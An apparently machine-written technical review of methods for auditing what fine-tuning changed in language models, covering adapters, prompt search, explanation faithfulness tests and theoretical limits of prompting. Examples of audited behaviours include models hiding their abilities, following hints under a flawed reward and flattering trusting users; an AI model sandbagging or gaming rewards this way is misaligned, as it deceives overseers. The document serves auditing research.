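To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to a GPT-5 agent and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. The 33 test models included ones trained on false facts, bad advice or a word-guessing game. With the results and five chances to question the models, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent without the results managed 39%, even with 50 chances. When graded on details, the first agent earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models and the second for 1%.

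This success depends heavily on how the models were trained. When every training example concerns cake, for instance, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely even in unrelated contexts. Minder and colleagues removed this constant bias and found that predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse, while predictions on ordinary text improved for two of three models. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text during fine-tuning left too little trace for the agents to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning reliably. The broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no readable trace.

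The same problem could inflate the results for adapters, because many of the models used to train and test them were also fine-tuned on narrow data. Shenoy and colleagues took precautions, such as mixing in ordinary conversations, but real fine-tuning data may still be more varied.

### Compared with a searched prompt

These methods and prompt search need different things and produce different kinds of answer.

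| Method | Access needed | Labelled models needed | Form of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt search | original model, with the training data or reward | none | text already tested as a prompt |
| Direct question | fine-tuned model, through chat | none | untested statement |
| Adapter | fine-tuned model's weights, and the original to train the adapter | hundreds or thousands | untested statement |
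| Activation differences | internal activity of both models | none | words and exaggerated responses |

A company that offers fine-tuning sees its customers' data, so it can run SALVE before training anything. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model without its data needs one of the other methods. An adapter is convenient here because it is trained once and then works on any number of models fine-tuned from the same original. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a separate language model to read raw weights, but they tested it only on toy models of about 2,000 parameters.

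Adapters are worse at reporting behaviours the original model already had than those added by fine-tuning. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours, which the adapter named in 22% and 26% of answers when fine-tuning had added them after the adapter's training, but in only 8% and 10% when the original model already had them. Prompts found by search similarly tend to miss what the original model already did.

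An adapter's answer is usually a plain statement, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". An auditor could rewrite this as an instruction and run it on the original model, but the adapter's training doesn't select for statements that work as prompts. Prompt search does, so the auditor at least knows that the text it finds has an effect. But an adapter could in principle report a change that no prompt reproduces, such as the improved letter counting that Dubiński and colleagues found.

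All these methods can produce plausible but false descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues report that their adapter often attributes behaviours from its own training set to a model, especially when the model has no hidden behaviour to report. The adapter's output claimed that a model was hiding its abilities in 33.0% of answers from models that were and 15.8% of answers from models that were not. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding its abilities, one such claim raises that chance only to about 19%. Further answers from the same model add less evidence than they seem to, because an adapter that makes a false claim once may well repeat it.

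SALVE's texts also contain made-up details, like the warning about carbs, but an auditor with the training data can delete a sentence and see whether the loss changes. The same check could work on an adapter's statements, since SALVE can score any text. For example, "You love cats" would lower the loss on the cat numbers, but a made-up fondness for tidal pools, one of the quirks in Shenoy and colleagues' training set, probably would not.

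## How can the faithfulness of a description be tested?

An auditor who has both the original model and the trained one can test a description from any of these methods, even without the training data. The auditor adds the description to the original model's prompt and measures how much more often its answers match the trained model's than they did without the description.

### The recovered share

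Agreement here is the share of test questions on which the original model gives the trained model's answer. The trained model never sees the description. The measure, which has the same form as the share closed in plug-in evaluation, is

recovered share = (agreement with the description − agreement without it) / (full agreement − agreement without it)

In an invented example, a company trains a model on a flawed reward, and a search returns the description "If the question contains a hint, choose the answer it points to. Keep your reasoning short." The original model matches the trained model on 700 of 1,000 test questions without the description and on 850 with it. The recovered share is (850 − 700) / (1,000 − 700), or 50%.

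| Questions | Matches without the description | Matches with it | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 with a hint | 60 | 190 | 93% |
| 800 without a hint | 640 | 660 | 12.5% |
| All 1,000 | 700 | 850 | 50% |

The description captures one behaviour, following hints, but misses most of the other changes from training. The overall figure does not show this, and it also depends on the mix of questions. If half of the questions had contained a hint and the match rates had stayed the same, the description would have recovered 75%.

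Subtracting the agreement without the description shows how much the description adds. If agreement is 85% with the description and 70% without it, the description adds only 15 percentage points. SALVE's share of the possible drop in loss also corrects for this baseline, but the soft-prompt translator's 32% does not. Loss is also the better measure for long responses, which rarely match word for word.

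The ceiling on agreement may be below 100%, because a model that samples its answers sometimes gives different answers to the same question. If two runs of the trained model match on only 950 questions, 950 is the fairer ceiling and the description recovers 60%. The formula also counts only the net change. The 20 extra matches on questions without hints could be 50 gained and 30 lost, which would give that 12.5% a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 23%.

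### What a high share can hide

A high recovered share shows that the text moves the original model towards the trained one, but a poor description could also do this. Each test below checks for one way that could happen.

| Test | Result that counts against the description | Likely reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try new kinds of input, such as hints in a footnote | Agreement does not rise | The text fits only the kinds of question used in the search |
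| Count only questions the trained model gets wrong | Agreement does not rise | The text describes the task and not the model |
| Delete one sentence | Agreement stays the same | The sentence adds nothing or repeats another |
| Repeat the search | Other runs never mention hints | The detail is an accident of one run |
| Run the search on data from a model without the trait | The text still mentions hints | The search produces such text whatever the data |
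| Give the text to a different model | That model does not behave like the trained one | The wording has a special effect on the original model |
| Ask people to predict the trained model's answers | The text does not help them | Its effect does not come from a meaning people can read |

No single test is enough. Deleting a sentence can show that it matters but not that it describes anything, as Biddulph and Carroll found with the remnants in their sanitised prompts. Repeated searches that use the same proposer can share its habits. Different models can also share odd associations. The word "lack", for example, shortened Gemini's answers as well as Gemma's, so testing a description on another model cannot fully replace testing it on people.

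New questions are necessary in every case, because the search chose the text for its score on the old ones. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove a limit on how misleading the old score can be. They count a prompt as successful on an example if its loss there is below a chosen threshold. For a vocabulary of T tokens, N random examples and every prompt of up to L tokens, the success rate on the examples differs from the rate on all data by at most

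[√(8 L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))] / √N

with probability 1 − δ. For a 30-token prompt, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 95% confidence, keeping the difference below 10 percentage points takes about 270,000 examples. That is a worst-case figure, and it is so large because it allows the search to pick any prompt after seeing the examples. If the auditor fixes the prompt first and then draws new examples, a standard statistical bound (Hoeffding's inequality) requires only about 185.

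### Neuron explanations on new inputs

Early work on single neurons showed how a description can score well and then fail on new inputs. In 2023, Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to write explanations for 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activity on ten pieces of text, five containing the tokens that activated the neuron most and five chosen at random. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

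Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, took 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that had scored at least 0.8 and tested each in two ways. In one, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words and phrases that fitted the explanation, and the researchers checked whether the neuron responded to those words and phrases. In the other, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of what their explanations covered, and the explanations covered 50% of what the neurons responded to. One neuron, which supposedly detected four-digit years, responded to "1959" in one sentence but not to "2003" in another.

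Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show why the original score missed such errors. The neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The score can reflect the mistake only if at least one of the five random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A tester who writes sentences containing "2001" finds the error immediately. Similarly, if a long optimised prompt contains a sentence about an unusual situation, random questions will rarely test it, so the tester should write inputs for each claim in the prompt.

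Their comparison with random neurons shows why controls matter. They trained a simple classifier on the activity of 16 neurons whose explanations matched a concept. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages above, was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for single neurons without a classifier. The same kind of classifier trained on 16 randomly chosen neurons reached 0.69, so most of the improvement over single neurons did not depend on the explanations.

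Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons had the causal role that the explanations implied. For example, they could run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but give a neuron the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carried the year, the model should now answer 2001. They did this with groups of neurons, and on most tasks, except those involving numbers, the groups chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the concept worked far better, so more suitable neurons existed. However, they never found a task where changing a single neuron was enough to change the model's behaviour. Part of the problem may therefore be that a single neuron is the wrong thing to describe.

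Vague wording makes these tests less certain. One explanation was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which may or may not include question marks, and more than 30% of the explanations contained the phrase "related to". Two testers could reasonably choose different test sentences and reach different conclusions. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. Running a description as a prompt avoids this disagreement because the model interprets the words, but a person might interpret them differently.

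### Predicting a model from its explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measured whether people could use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its other answers, a property the paper calls counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, it is right about penguins, but its explanation has misled the reader about the model.

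The test on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, worked as follows.

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write ten related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. People decide which answer the explanation implies for each new question, or that it implies none.
4. The researchers drop the questions with no implied answer and run the model on the rest. Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's answers.

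Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. It then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there.

People also rated how convincing the explanations were, and these ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02). The raters' scores correlated with one another at about 0.38, so disagreement between raters does not explain the near-zero correlation with precision. This result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier warning against judging faithfulness by eye.

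Chen and colleagues checked whether the test could detect bad explanations by forcing models to justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They also compared GPT-4 with people as a reader of explanations. Agreement between GPT-4 and people was 0.49, compared with 0.50 among people, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A language model can therefore replace human readers on at least some tasks, which makes larger tests practical.

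However, precision does not measure how much the reader learned from the explanation. The models answered about 76% of the original StrategyQA questions correctly, so a reader who ignored the explanations but knew the right answers might have predicted the models' answers nearly as well.

### With and without the explanation

The remedy is to have the reader predict twice. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the reader first sees the original question, the model's answer and a new question, and predicts how the model will answer the new one. The reader then sees the explanation as well and predicts again. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses two such phases with both people and language models as readers.

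Dividing a reader's improvement by the most they could have improved gives another recovered share, based on the reader's predictions instead of the original model's answers. If a reader were right 76% of the time without the explanations and 80% with them, the explanations would have recovered only 4 of a possible 24 percentage points, or about 17%.

Explanations can be useless when measured against such a baseline. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes, using five reader models that ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations that Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave without extra training did not improve the readers' predictions at all. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations listed specific changes to the input that would alter their behaviour, but these confident claims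 were often wrong. The new explanations made the weak readers' predictions better and the strong readers' predictions worse, perhaps because the strong readers already predicted well and bad advice could lower their accuracy more. Explanations may be more useful for simpler behaviour, such as classifying structured data.

A reader model can also distort the result by solving the new question itself and assuming that the other model will get it right. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a warning in the reader's instructions that the other model sometimes makes mistakes. Questions that the other model gets wrong are especially useful, since knowing the right answer doesn't help the reader predict the model's answer.

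Another risk is leakage, where an explanation in words gives away the answer that the reader is supposed to predict (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 2026). An optimised prompt could do the same if it contains worked examples and the test includes them or close copies of them.

A searched prompt is supposed to describe the model's behaviour in general, so a tester can use any input the prompt covers. In this respect it is easier to test than an explanation of a single answer, which applies only to related questions. Long responses make testing harder, because a reader could understand the model perfectly and still not guess its exact words. Chen and colleagues suggest showing readers the real response among several fakes and asking them to pick it out. Hu and colleagues' auditor test of SALVE's texts came close to a reader test, but its predictions concerned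 general traits. A stricter test would require predicting the model's answers to particular inputs.

### What a prompt cannot change

A low recovered share may mean that no prompt can reproduce what training did. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, trace one reason to the model's attention heads. At each position, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens it can see. Adding a prompt gives it more tokens to look at, and these take some of the weight. If the prompt takes a share a_i at position i, the weight on every other token j becomes

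new weight_ij = (1 − a_i) × old weight_ij

Suppose a head gives three words of a question weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a prompt takes half the total. The weights become 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, so the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Fine-tuning could reverse that order. For a prompt of one token, the head's output becomes

new output_i = a_i × v + (1 − a_i) × old output_i

where v is a vector that depends on the prompt and not on the question. A longer prompt allows more directions for v. These equations describe a written prompt's effect on the first attention layer. A prompt can change attention in later layers indirectly, by changing what they receive, though Petrov and colleagues show that this is still more limited than changing the weights.

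They tested the consequences on small models with prefix-tuning, which trains vectors at every layer and is therefore more powerful than a soft prompt or a written one. They first trained a model with one layer and one attention head to sort digits in ascending order. Fine-tuning the model to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, but training a prefix gave 0%, because the head still attended to the smallest digits first.

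A prefix could select any of four tasks a model had already learned, including sorting digits and adding 1 to each. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine those two tasks with 93% accuracy. But a prefix scored 0% on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1), while LoRA with the same number of trainable parameters scored 92%. A prompt can therefore bring out or combine skills the model has but may fail to add a new one. This fits Dubiński and colleagues' finding that training improved letter counting far more than any prompt they tried.

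Petrov and colleagues caution that their models are toys, and later theory shows that the limits depend on the weights. In 2024, they proved that for some weights, a prefix can make a transformer approximate any function from one sequence to another. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, prove that even a one-layer attention network with random weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given the right soft prompt. The network then works like a kernel estimator, which answers a query by averaging stored values, with more weight on those stored near the query. Such a prompt is more like a table of answers than a rule, so translating it into words would not give a short description. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves an upper bound on how much new information a prompt of any length can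 supply to a given transformer, so the table cannot grow indefinitely.

### Learned vectors, words and coins

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain the limits in terms of belief. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, with a new coin of random bias for each sequence. The networks learn to estimate the bias from the flips so far. A prompt of made-up flips can make a network predict as if the coin had a particular bias.

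They then adapted the networks to a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Six learned vectors made the predictions as good as possible, but even the best sequence of six actual flips did not. A longer sequence of flips could in theory achieve this, so in this case a low recovered share for a written prompt could just mean that the prompt is too short.

The second target was a mixture in which each sequence came from one of two coins, with heads either 20% or 80% of the time. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another head is 80%, but the original network should predict about 92% because it allows for every possible bias. Adding flips to the prompt moves its predictions towards those for a single bias, so no prompt can make it predict as if exactly two biases were possible. Soft prompts also fell short of the best possible predictions, even with 25 vectors, but fine-tuning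 reached them.

A large language model has been trained on text about mixtures of coins, so a sentence describing a mixture might work as a prompt even when a sequence of flips does not. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which tasks are new to a model that large.

A prompt's length also limits how much it can specify. There are about 2⁴⁶⁸ strings of 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, most of them unreadable, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If training taught a model 1,000 unrelated answers, a 30-token prompt could reproduce all of them only by luck. A short prompt can still cover many answers if they follow a single rule, such as "follow the hint".

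Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, prove a general version of this point. When a set of tasks contains more information than the prompts can carry, some tasks must share a prompt, and no improvement to the model or the search can remove the resulting error. In their example, a patient reports pain on a ten-point scale. Severities of 0.41 and 0.49 produce the same report, so a doctor who sees only the report has to treat both as about 0.45. Training could likewise teach a model to vary its flattery by fine degrees that a phrase like "flatter trusting users" doesn't distinguish.

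A longer text can carry more detail, but Yu and colleagues prove that a prompt can also be too long. A prompt much shorter than the required answer hardly changes the average loss per token. A vastly longer one can outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to any question with the same length and last token. These theorems concern extreme lengths, so they don't imply that a page-long prompt from GEPA is too long.

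### A poor search or a limited medium

If an auditor's description recovers 50%, a failed search for a better one doesn't prove that none exists. Yu and colleagues prove that finding the best prompt of practical length is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

Since every written prompt is also a soft prompt, training a soft prompt gives a useful estimate of how much of the change a written prompt could reproduce. Suppose the auditor in the hint example trains a soft prompt of the same length as the description. If it raises the matches from 700 to only 870, it recovers 57%, and the description's 50% is probably close to the limit for prompts of that length. If it reaches 985 matches, or 95%, a soft prompt can reproduce nearly all of the change, and the description falls short because of either the search or the difficulty of putting the vectors into words. Zhang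 and colleagues found a similar gap in mathematics, where their soft prompt worked far better than their written instruction. Soft-prompt training can also fail, so a low result suggests a limit but doesn't prove it.

The ceiling limits what a prompt can make the original model do, not what a reader can predict from a description. "Better at counting letters" would help a reader predict how Dubiński and colleagues' student model behaves, even if prompting the original model with those words recovered none of the improvement.
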